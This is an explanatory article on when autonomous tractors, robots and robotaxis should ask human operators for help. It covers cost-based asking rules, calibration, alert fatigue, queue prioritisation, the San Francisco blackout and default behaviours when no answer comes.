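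## When a machine should ask for help

A farmer supervising five tractors will often be looking at the wrong one when a problem occurs, or driving a grain cart with the tablet out of sight. The farmer can still learn of it in three ways. The farmer may happen to notice the problem, a fixed rule may set off an alert, or the machine may estimate how likely it is to be wrong and ask for help when that chance is too high.

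### Noticing, fixed rules and self-estimates

Relying on the operator to notice problems needs no extra software and is the only method that works for problems the machine cannot detect, such as a cultivator set too deep. But operators miss some problems. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited more than four minutes on average when the operator had not realized they needed attention.

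A fixed rule compares a measurement with a limit. Sabanto's *Warning*, a help page for its autonomous tractors, describes infrared sensors that sort obstacles into three zones by distance. An object in the farthest zone produces a warning that the tractor may soon pause. If the object reaches a nearer zone, the operator has to step in before the tractor can continue by itself. Such rules are easy to understand and test, but they don't account for what the object is. Driverless mine trucks sometimes stop because their systems mistake dust for an obstacle, according to *On the road with RST* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

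A machine that estimates its own uncertainty can take more of the situation into account. It might ask about a dark patch at dusk but not at noon. This method fails when the machine is confident but wrong, because it won't ask for help.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches on a real four-legged robot. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check whether the robot had labeled objects correctly, which kept them from watching it constantly.

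One session had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert if it moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used software trained on 134 simulated missions. The software requested help when the robot's recent progress and the map around it suggested that the robot was unlikely to get further alone and that a person's help was likely to work.

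| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by successful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The success figures are biased in favor of the learned requests. An alert counted as successful only if the person stepped in and the robot made progress before the next alert, so a robot that sent fewer alerts had longer to succeed after each one. Robots using the learned requests also explored more area, a measure without this bias. However, each person had only one robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when one person must divide their attention among several.

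People rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, so a manufacturer that only surveyed its customers would probably have missed the difference. Novices in the earlier tunnel experiment wanted the robot to ask for help, but Jiang and colleagues concluded from that experiment that operators also need to be able to step in without being asked.

### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule can compare the benefit of asking with its cost. Let p be the chance that the machine's own choice is wrong, e the chance that the operator's answer is wrong, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of the operator's attention and the delay. If the machine acts alone, the average loss is pL. If it asks, the average loss is eL, plus the cost c. Asking pays when eL + c is less than pL, or:

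$$(p - e)L > c$$

Suppose a tractor stops at dusk in front of a dark shape. Its software classifies the shape as a shadow, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and would drive on. Hitting a rock would cost $2,000 in repairs and lost work, while asking the farmer costs $5 in farmer and tractor time. With a clear picture, the farmer would be wrong 2% of the time. The left side of the rule is (0.10 − 0.02) × $2,000 = $160, far more than $5, so the tractor should ask.

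If the picture is blurred and the farmer would be wrong 12% of the time, the left side becomes (0.10 − 0.12) × $2,000 = −$40. Asking then makes the result worse even if the farmer's time is free, and a more expensive tractor would increase the loss. Asking becomes worthwhile again if the tractor turns on its lights and takes a better picture, or if somebody walks over to look.

The rule can also be written as a threshold for p:

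$$p > e + \frac{c}{L}$$

The tractor should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.25% with the clear picture, or above 12.25% with the blurred one. A manufacturer therefore must know how well farmers answer before it can choose a good threshold. It should measure this on the questions the machine would ask, which are likely to be harder than average.

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues tested a method close to this rule. The robot asked for help when its predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough. With simulated novices, it explored an average of 205 square meters, compared with 190 under the fixed rules. The full learned method, which also accounted for what would happen later in the mission, averaged 217.

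The rule leaves out some choices. If the tractor can safely go around the dark shape and leave $10 worth of ground untilled, that is better than asking. Asking costs $45 on average even with the clear picture ($40 from the farmer's mistakes and $5 for the interruption). If the shape could be a person, the tractor should stay stopped until someone is sure the way is clear. A 2% error rate is far too high for that decision, whether the error is the machine's or the farmer's.

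The cost c also depends on the rest of the fleet, because a question from one tractor delays help for the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of several software agents sharing one person to prove that whether an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out the problem of the blurred picture.

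### Confidence that matches the error rate

To use the rule, a machine needs a realistic estimate of p. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, so a calibrated machine that reports 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. If a tractor reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, p is really 0.3, and the tractor will sometimes act alone when it should ask for help.

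*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes expected calibration error, a common measure of the mismatch between a machine's confidence and its accuracy. The paper covers models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, but the measure works for any machine that reports its confidence. It groups decisions by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps. If a tractor makes 100 decisions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points. If it makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that gap is zero, and the overall error is 10 percentage points.

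A method called conformal prediction can set the threshold for asking from past examples. Suppose a manufacturer has 80 pictures for which it knows the right action, and wants the software to include the right action among its options at least 85% of the time:

1. For each picture, the software gives a probability to every possible action. The picture's score is one minus the probability given to the right action, so a high score means that the software was badly misled.
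2. The manufacturer sorts the scores and takes the one at position 81 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 69th lowest. Suppose that score is 0.70.
3. In the field, the tractor keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If only one remains, it acts. If "drive on" has 55% and "go around" has 35%, both remain, and it asks.

An early system called KnowNo used this method in 2023 to make a robot's language-model planner ask about ambiguous instructions. It assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removed that assumption by adding a "none of the above" option. If several actions remain, the robot asks which one the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide it by hand.

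The method was tested in simulation and on a robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or fitted a table leg into one of two holes. It generally met its 85% target for including the right options, and it asked fewer questions than the less well calibrated alternatives. When instructions were ambiguous, being able to ask raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. That is three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

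In the cup task, people had to guide the arm for about 6% of its movements, compared with 10% when they watched and decided for themselves when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help when several copies of its control software disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues counted answering a question as a single step of human effort. An operator who has to leave another machine, find the right one and read the question would spend more.

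The 85% target covers all decisions, including those where the robot asks for help, so it doesn't guarantee an error rate of 15% or less when the robot acts alone. If the robot acts alone in half of its decisions and all the errors fall in that half, it could be wrong in 30% of them. A manufacturer should measure the error rate for these decisions separately before using such a system.

Similar methods limit how often a machine raises an alarm during a run that would have succeeded. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) set their alarm thresholds using successful runs. According to the second, the limit no longer strictly holds when the surroundings, the operators' behavior or the sensors change. A tractor calibrated on dry soil in May could be overconfident in October mud.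 Comparing its confidence with actual outcomes each season and after each software update would reveal this.

Software can miss even a good warning signal if it averages the signal over time. Suppose a machine's uncertainty is 0.1 for 58 seconds and jumps to 0.9 for the two seconds before a failure. The average over the minute is only 0.13. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) instead uses the highest uncertainty within short time windows. It also gives more weight to unsteady movements, because successful runs can contain brief, harmless peaks.

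The warning may also come too late for a person to use. *LM-X* (2026) reports that better training increased the average warning before a failure from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds across seven real-world tasks, with the alarm set to go off in 10% of successful runs. In the queueing example, an operator with ten tractors takes more than a minute on average to reach a request. A machine that detects a coming failure should therefore stop or slow down by itself before it asks for help.

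### One real alert in a hundred

Because real hazards are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a tractor meets one real hazard every 200 hours and always detects it, but also gives a false alert every two hours. In 200 hours, the farmer gets 100 false alerts and one real one, so about 1% are real. If the tractor checks its surroundings once a second, it makes 7,200 checks for each false alert and gets more than 99.98% of them right.

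With ten such tractors, the farmer gets a false alert every 12 minutes and a real one every 20 hours. Cutting the false alerts to one every 20 hours per tractor would raise the share of real alerts to 1 in 11. Half of the alerts would be real only if false alerts were as rare as the hazards.

Alerts can be worth sending even when few of them are real. If each alert costs the farmer $5 and a collision costs $2,000, 101 alerts cost about $500 and could prevent one collision. They would pay for themselves even if the farmer responded correctly to only a little over a quarter of the real hazards. But the farmer may get used to dismissing alerts and tap "drive on" without looking at the picture. False alerts then increase e, the chance of a wrong answer, as well as taking up time.

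Something similar happened at Northparkes, the Australian mine with semi-autonomous underground loaders. While the mine was introducing the loaders, the system sent operators many fault messages that were useful to the engineers setting it up but not for daily work, and operators had to acknowledge each one. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that operators became so used to these messages that, at least once, an operator failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences.

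The mine then reduced the number of alarms. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues don't report the size of the reduction or operators' response times before and after it, so the case shows the problem more clearly than it shows how well the solution worked.

Northparkes also found ways to give operators information without interrupting them. Wheels that spun during loading were wearing out, but operators found the spinning hard to see on video, so the mine added a sensor that changed the color of the wheels on a diagram of the loader. Loaders also kept hitting the tunnel walls, so the mine made the diagram change color when a loader was near a wall, and the loader braked automatically if necessary.

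The problem also occurs outside control rooms. Burgess-Limerick, in *Human-systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction fatalities*, observed collision warning systems in mine vehicles that gave frequent nuisance alarms and did not rank alarms by importance. Burgess-Limerick recommends removing unnecessary sounds and following an important alarm with a spoken instruction. A fleet app could similarly log routine faults for the technician and sound an alarm only for problems the operator has to deal with.

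### Letting someone else check first

Another solution is to have somebody else remove the false alerts before they reach the farmer. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), several people independently checked the tractor's pictures each time it stopped. If they all agreed that nothing was there, they restarted the tractor, usually within about 23 seconds.

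If reviewers like these cleared every false alert in the example, the farmer with ten tractors would get one alert every 20 hours instead of one every 12 minutes. Requiring all of them to agree before clearing an alert makes them less likely to dismiss a real obstacle, but they may still make the same mistake if they all see the same poor picture.

Carbon Robotics' trained staff in Washington state can monitor tractors on farms and take control when one meets something unexpected, such as an irrigation line, according to GeekWire's *Carbon Robotics unveils AutoTractor*. The company says that frequent stops requiring the farmer are a barrier to wider use of driverless tractors, as Precision Farming Dealer's *Carbon Robotics Introduces Tractor Autonomy Solution with Real-Time Remote Supervision and Control* reports. It has an interest in saying so because it sells remote supervision. Remote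 staff know the machine better than most farmers do, but the farmer is more likely to recognize obstacles on the farm, such as an old well cover.

### How to word the request

When a question does reach the farmer, it should be possible to answer without knowing how the software works. "Perception confidence below threshold" would mean little to most farmers. A better request for the tractor at dusk would show the front camera's picture with the dark shape circled, and read:

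If Tractor 6 can't classify a shape in its path as a shadow or a solid object, it should stop and ask the operator which it is. The message should circle the shape and explain what the tractor will do after each answer. If the operator answers "shadow," the tractor will drive over it. If the operator answers "solid object," the tractor will go around it and leave about 10 meters untilled. If the operator answers "I can't tell," the tractor will stay stopped until the operator checks, and it will also stay stopped if the operator doesn't answer.

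The question is closed, so the farmer only has to choose an answer, and each answer comes with its consequence. The last line gives the machine's default behavior when it has no valid instruction. Without the third answer, the farmer would have to choose between the first two and might guess wrong.

Deere's 2022 tractor gave farmers a similar choice when it found a real obstacle. They could send the tractor around it and leave a small part of the field unfinished, or come and move the obstacle.

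The picture should show whatever the answer depends on. At the mine in the Jimblebar study, controllers sometimes had to tell a truck remotely to tip its load. They were supposed to check a traffic light at the dump first, but trucks still sometimes tipped on a red light. Showing the light beside the "tip" button in the request would make this mistake less likely, and locking the button while the light is red could prevent it.

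Help pages can explain a warning in more detail. Sabanto's page explains what the obstacle warning is, why the operator is seeing it and what to do next. It also suggests marking the object on the map so that the tractor avoids it in future and the operator doesn't have to respond to the same warning on every pass.

These recommendations are mostly design judgment. The fixed-rule alerts in the robot experiment used a generic message, but Jiang and colleagues did not test different wordings. A dealer could test wordings cheaply by showing farmers recorded stops with two versions of the request and counting the wrong answers to each.

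### Questions that answer themselves

Some machines that ask for help solve the problem while they wait for an answer. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, several companies described how their vehicles ask for help. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks send requests in situations such as an unusual road closure. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve maneuvers that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior.

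Waymo's robotaxis contact an agent in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, according to the company's letter. Agents typically answer within seconds, but the vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies.

This suggests that Waymo has set a low threshold for asking. That can make sense under the rule, because c is small when the vehicle keeps driving and someone is already on duty to answer. Asking early also means help is on its way if the vehicle turns out to need it. For a farmer who has to climb down from a combine to read each question, c is much larger, so a tractor with the same threshold would probably ask too often.

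The letter doesn't show whether the threshold is a good one even for Waymo. The company withheld the number of requests, so the minority that agents answer could still be a lot of work. Vehicles that resolve their own requests may also resolve them wrongly. To judge the threshold, Waymo would need to check how often the vehicles' own answers were right and how much of the agents' time the withdrawn requests took.

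The model that Wang and colleagues developed helps explain when a machine should stop trying alone. It describes software agents searching records for missing information, but the same calculation applies to a tractor that keeps trying to get a clearer view. Let r be the chance that the tractor can solve the problem at all, and a the chance that any one attempt works if it can. After k failed attempts, the chance that the next one works is:

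$$\frac{r\,a\,(1-a)^k}{1-r+r\,(1-a)^k}$$

If r is 0.8 and a is 0.5, the first attempt has a 40% chance of working. The chance drops to 33% after one failure, then to 25%, 17% and 10% with further failures, because each one makes it more likely that the tractor cannot solve the problem alone. Eventually, another attempt is worth less than the time it takes.

A tractor can ask for help while it keeps trying to solve the problem itself. In the model, an agent can keep searching after it sends a question and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A farm app could do the same by listing a stopped tractor immediately but making a sound only if the tractor is still stopped after, say, 20 seconds. A farmer already looking at the screen could help at once, while one doing other work would be alerted only to problems that lasted. The delay would be suitable only for a tractor that has stopped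 safely, and never for a warning that someone is in danger.

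## When many machines need help at once

Delaying an alert for 20 seconds works when one tractor is stuck and may free itself. But if dust blinds ten tractors in the same field, all ten will probably still be stopped after 20 seconds, and ten alerts will sound at once. These are correlated requests for help, which arrive together because they share a cause.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

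In the queueing example, ten tractors that each need two minutes of help at a time produce about 14 requests an hour. Suppose a dust cloud also stops all ten at the same time once a week. This adds ten requests to the roughly 830 in a 60-hour week, an increase of about 1% that anyone who sets staffing by average demand would hardly notice.

During the dust cloud, though, the farmer helps the first tractor immediately, the second after two minutes and the last after 18. If n machines stop together and each takes the interaction time IT to help, the average wait is:

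$$W = \frac{n-1}{2} \times IT$$

That is nine minutes for ten tractors and 19 minutes for twenty.

Sharing the fleet between operators shortens waits only when machines stop independently, because then one operator is often free while the other is busy. If two operators share 20 tractors and all 20 stop at once, both operators are busy and the average wait is nine minutes again.

### The San Francisco blackout

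The best-documented example comes from robotaxis. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

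Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours after the first traffic lights went dark around noon. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above the usual level and agents fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

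Waymo's cars handled most of the dark signals they reached that day, crossing more than 7,000, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The city's hearing record, published by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo's figure counts stops, and only 829 of its cars drove in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

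Stopped cars also obstructed emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of its emergency services as well, describes three cases:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in. This was more than two hours before the surge in requests.
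- A disabled car stopped an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Another car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, on its way to a fire reported at 5:32 p.m.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. According to city records, first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

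On January 9, 2026, Waymo declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The hearing record lists the ratio of remote operators to cars as undisclosed, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported Waymo's figure of 70 for about 3,000 cars. That figure doesn't show how many people were working on the night of the blackout.

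The most important omission is how long each stop lasted. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once, so the 96% figure doesn't show how quickly agents answered.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that what happened in the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports this. Traffic lights had been dark for about five hours before the queue became unmanageable, and Waymo did not add an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark lights until afterwards. The company also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often, and a system for prioritizing problems.

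These changes help more with blackouts than with other causes. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby reported losing phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once.

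### Mines, farms and warehouses

A single fault can stop many machines at once. If a mine's radio mast fails and 25 trucks stop, the controller cannot reach any of them, so working through the alerts achieves nothing. The controller should get the mast repaired and warn people in the pit that the trucks could move again when the radio comes back. All 25 may then need a check before they restart. At two minutes per check, the last truck would wait 48 minutes for its turn. Trucks at the front of a line on a ramp have to go first, because those behind cannot pass.

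On a farm, rain might produce ten requests that look unrelated, such as a slipping wheel on one tractor and mud on the camera of another. A farmer who knows the field can see that the soil is too wet to work and answer all ten with one decision. Dust may also block every tractor's sensors, but the farmer would need to check each tractor separately because any one of the clouds could be hiding a person.

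In a warehouse, a dropped pallet might stop two robots, which then block six more. The operator gets eight requests, but only moving the pallet will help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith described a similar problem in pictures of the blackout, which showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for software that treats each car as independent. Smith also suggested that sorting requests poorly could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo has not published enough to show whether this happened.

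A fleet app could help by grouping requests that start close together in time and place. The operator would learn much more from one alert, "Eight robots stopped near aisle 12", than from eight separate alerts.

### Choosing which machine to help first

Once the operator has dealt with any shared cause, some machines will still need individual help. Suppose four tractors are waiting, and the farmer can fix each problem from the screen:

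| Tractor, in order of arrival | Problem | Cost of delay per minute | Time to fix | Cost divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One wheel close to a ditch | $2 | 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| 2 | Asking about a shadow | $1 | 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 3 | Blocking the only gate | $8 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 | Sticking out into a public road | $3 | 5 minutes | 0.6 |

The simplest order is first come, first served, but the tractor at the gate then has to wait 11 minutes while the farmer deals with the ditch and the shadow. Another option is to rank the machines by danger, so that the tractor on the road comes first and the one by the ditch second.

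Smith's rule, which comes from a 1956 paper by a different Smith, divides each machine's cost of delay by the time needed to fix it and starts with the highest result. To see why this works, compare two neighboring jobs in the queue, i and j. Let d be the cost of delay per minute and h the handling time. Doing i first makes j wait an extra hᵢ minutes, at a cost of dⱼhᵢ. Doing j first costs dᵢhⱼ. So i should go first when dⱼhᵢ is less than dᵢhⱼ, or:

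$$\frac{d_i}{h_i} > \frac{d_j}{h_j}$$

If the operator helps tractor 3 before tractor 1, tractor 1 waits four extra minutes, which costs $8. If the operator helps tractor 1 first, tractor 3 waits ten extra minutes, which costs $80. Swapping adjacent tractors until no swap saves money produces the cheapest order for the whole queue.

| Rule | Order | Total cost of delay | Road clear after |
|---|---|---|---|
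| First come, first served | 1, 2, 3, 4 | $211 | 20 minutes |
| Highest danger first | 4, 1, 3, 2 | $217 | 5 minutes |
| Smith's rule | 3, 2, 4, 1 | $107 | 10 minutes |
| Road first, then Smith's rule | 4, 3, 2, 1 | $137 | 5 minutes |

Smith's rule halves the cost of first come, first served, but it leaves a tractor in the road for ten minutes because the $3 covers only lost work, not the risk to drivers. Ranking every machine by danger clears the road quickly, but the operator then spends ten minutes on a small risk at the ditch while the gate stays blocked. The last order is the best of the four, clearing the road five minutes sooner than Smith's rule for $30 more. A farm or mine should therefore put any machine that endangers people at the front and use Smith's rule for the rest.

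The cost of delay used in the rule should include the delay to every machine stuck behind the one in question, which is why the gate tractor's figure is so high. New operators may misjudge how long a fix will take, so the software should estimate this from past cases. If quick requests keep arriving, a slow job could wait all day, so each machine needs a maximum wait after which it moves to the front of the queue.

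### Machines that may recover while they wait

Smith's rule assumes that a stopped machine stays stopped until the operator helps it. But one tractor may free itself while another gets more deeply stuck. Mathematicians call deciding which machine to help, while the others keep changing, a restless-bandit problem. The "bandits" are slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a gambler must choose which to play next. They are "restless" because they change even when nobody is playing them.

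A common solution is to score each machine by how much the operator's attention would save now, and the operator helps the machine with the highest score. As a simplified example, suppose two stopped tractors each lose $3 of work a minute and each need one minute of help. One has a 90% chance of freeing itself each minute, so it would lose about $3.33 on average if left alone. The other has a 10% chance and would lose about $30. Either tractor would lose $3 while being helped, so helping saves about $0.33 on the first and $27 on the second. Smith's rule would rank them equally. According to Wang and colleagues, Dahiya and others worked out in 2022 when scores of this type apply to one operator helping several robots.

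However, Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each machine separately can always find the best order when machines may answer their own questions while they wait. Their example has three software agents that share one person, who answers one question at a time:

- Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but A has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself.
- Agent B's delay cost is 1, and B has a 10% chance.
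- Agent C's delay cost is 0.5, and C cannot find the answer without the person.

If only machines A and B are waiting, the operator should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the operator should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the operator free for C.

The researchers' method calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds up these delays. With three or four tasks, it cost 1.1% less on average than a similar method that ignored the delays, and with 48 tasks, it cost 12.1% less. A farmer with a few tractors would therefore gain little from the extra calculation, while a large warehouse might gain more.

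The method also suits an ordinary busy hour better than a problem that affects every machine at once. The model assumes each agent's chance of finding its answer is independent of the others', and that the person answers each question separately. In a dust storm, none of the ten tractors can see, so waiting doesn't help any of them.

### One answer for many machines

When many machines ask the same question, the operator can answer it once for all of them. Waymo now does this for blackouts. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's director of product management told the city that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. On a farm, one three-minute decision about wet soil could replace 20 minutes of separate answers.

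When the farmer gives one answer for a group of tractors, one mistake affects all of them. Suppose the farmer answers wrongly 2% of the time. Ten separate answers would contain 0.2 mistakes on average, nearly always one at a time if the mistakes are independent. One answer applied to ten tractors also produces 0.2 mistakes on average, counting one per tractor, but it has a 2% chance of producing ten at once. If each mistake costs $2,000, the farmer could lose $20,000 in a minute. Trying the answer on one tractor first reduces this risk. If a mistake always shows up on the first tractor, the average falls to 0.02, lower than with separate answers.

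Machines that seem to be in the same situation may not be. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car that treated the dark light as a four-way stop could have done the wrong thing. A group answer should therefore apply only to machines that need help for the same reason, in a defined area and for a limited time, and each machine should keep using its own obstacle detection. Telling machines to stay stopped is usually safe if they are already standing somewhere safe. Telling them all to drive on needs much more care, and no one should give that answer when the question is whether a shape is a person.

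Software updates carry a similar risk, because they change every vehicle's behavior at once. During a six-week recall, Waymo updated its cars to handle emergency road closures and construction better, after videos showed some of them driving into freeway construction zones (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November 2026, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The later encounters may have had a different cause, but they show that a correction sent to a whole fleet still needs checking on the road.

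### Withdrawing the fleet

If the operator has no good answer, the fleet can withdraw to a safe state, such as parking clear of the road. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Some of those reports may describe cars that had been stuck for a while, but they suggest that withdrawal is slow once the roads are full.

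Withdrawal would probably have been easier at 4 p.m., before the backlog. An automatic trigger could start it earlier, but it has to avoid reacting to ordinary busy periods. With the farmer's ten tractors, three or more requests would arrive by chance in the same two minutes about four times in a twelve-hour day. Five or more would arrive together only about once every three weeks. The trigger could therefore warn the farmer of a possible shared cause at three requests and withdraw the fleet automatically at five. Counting only requests with similar symptoms from the same area would reduce false triggers further.

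Whatever causes many machines to need help at once can also affect the place they retreat to. Waymo's facilities lost power on the day of the blackout. At a mine without a network, trucks may be unable to go anywhere. On July 4, a car without phone service might not have received an order to leave. Machines therefore need a stored default behavior, and the right one depends on where they are.

### Who to call next, and how soon

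Some problems will need other people, so an escalation ladder sets out in advance whom the operator should call, in what order and after how long. But during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's hotline for first responders was as overloaded as the remote agents. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

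The problem eventually reached the mayor, who texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck near Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). A dispatcher was still on hold about the same car at 5:53. The city says it had needed a text from the mayor to get a response once before, in June 2025.

California has since set time limits in rules it updated on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). When officials mark out an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). Answering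 a call does not move a car, so a useful ladder also needs limits on how long a machine may stay stuck.

A farm's ladder might look like this, with times based on design judgment:

| Who | When | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | At once | Looks for a shared cause, and holds or answers the group |
| Colleague or neighbor on site | After 2 minutes, if machines are still waiting for help | Goes to the machines and reports what is there |
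| Dealer's technician | After 15 minutes, or at once for a mechanical fault | Diagnoses the fault and recovers the machine |
| Manufacturer's support desk | After 30 minutes, or at once if several machines show the same software fault | Checks for a fault across the fleet |
| Emergency services | At once if anyone is hurt or in danger | Protect people |

Emergency services are at the bottom of the table because the operator should rarely need them. The operator should call them immediately when someone is in danger, but not to recover a stuck machine. At the March hearing, the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance".

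The time limits should apply to the whole event, not to each machine. If ten tractors stop and each takes two minutes to help, a two-minute limit per tractor would pass about eight of them to the colleague at once, where they would still have to wait. The operator should instead call the colleague once, describe the shared cause and say which machine to visit first.

Each person on the ladder should also be reachable if the original cause spreads. People on site may need radios in case the mobile network fails. The manufacturer's support desk could get many calls at once if a dust storm hits a whole county. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments measured waiting time, wants the US government to require backup remote operations for such failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A farmer can at least ask the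 dealer how many calls the desk can take at once.

San Francisco has asked the state to make companies test their emergency plans with local agencies, starting with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. A farm could run a smaller exercise before planting. The farmer would pretend that all ten tractors had stopped and the phones weren't working, then try to reach each person on the list and time how long it took.

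## What machines do when nobody answers

While the farmer in this exercise works through the list of phone numbers, ten tractors are standing in the field without instructions. Someone must choose their default behavior in advance, because there may be nobody available to choose it at the time. Stopping is often the right default, but a truck may be unable to stop on a wet ramp, and a stopped machine may start again with someone beside it.

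### Five possible defaults

A machine without a valid instruction can do one of five things:

| Default | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The route is already clear, the sensors work and a stop signal can still reach the machine | The connection has failed, or the unanswered question is whether the way is clear |
| Slow down | The machine can still detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop | Something is already too close, or faster traffic is coming from behind |
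| Stop in place | The ground is firm and fairly level, and nobody needs the space | The machine is sliding, or would block a gate, a ramp or a public road |
| Move to a safe place | The machine knows its position, can detect people and has a clear route | Its position or sensors are in doubt |
| Shut down | The machine is standing securely and its brakes hold without power | It is still moving, or needs power to hold up a load |

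The right default depends on both where the machine is and what has failed. If a tractor loses its connection in a gateway but its cameras still work, it can drive a few meters into the field and stop there. If mud covers the cameras, it should stop in the gateway, even though it blocks the way, because it can't see where it is going.

When nobody answers, a self-driving car can perform a maneuver that ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term means only that the risk is the lowest available. The international standards body ISO classifies these maneuvers in *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), and one of them is a stop within the lane. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis that stopped to wait for answers blocked intersections and emergency vehicles.

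A machine can also go through several defaults in turn. If a tractor has stopped and sent a query about a dark shape, and nobody answers for an hour, it could lower its tool to the ground and switch off the engine, but keep its lights and radio on so that people can find it.

### Heartbeats and check-ins

A machine needs a way to detect that its connection has failed. One method is a heartbeat, a short message that the control system sends at a fixed interval, such as twice a second. Each message restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out before the next message arrives, the machine begins its default behavior.

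The time limit affects how far a machine travels before it stops. Let v be its speed, T the time limit, t the time the brakes take to respond and a the rate at which they slow the machine. The distance traveled after the last heartbeat is:

$$d = v(T+t) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

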